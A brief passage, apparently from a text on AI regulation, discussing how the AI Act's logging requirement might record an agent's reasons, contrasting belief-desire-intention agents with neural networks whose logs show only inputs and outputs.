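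The logging requirement that the delegated acts must carry over from the AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of an agent's reasons. The log of a belief-desire-intention agent could distinguish the two speeding cars by showing why each was speeding. A neural network's log might contain only its inputs and outputs, so an investigator would have to infer the reason.
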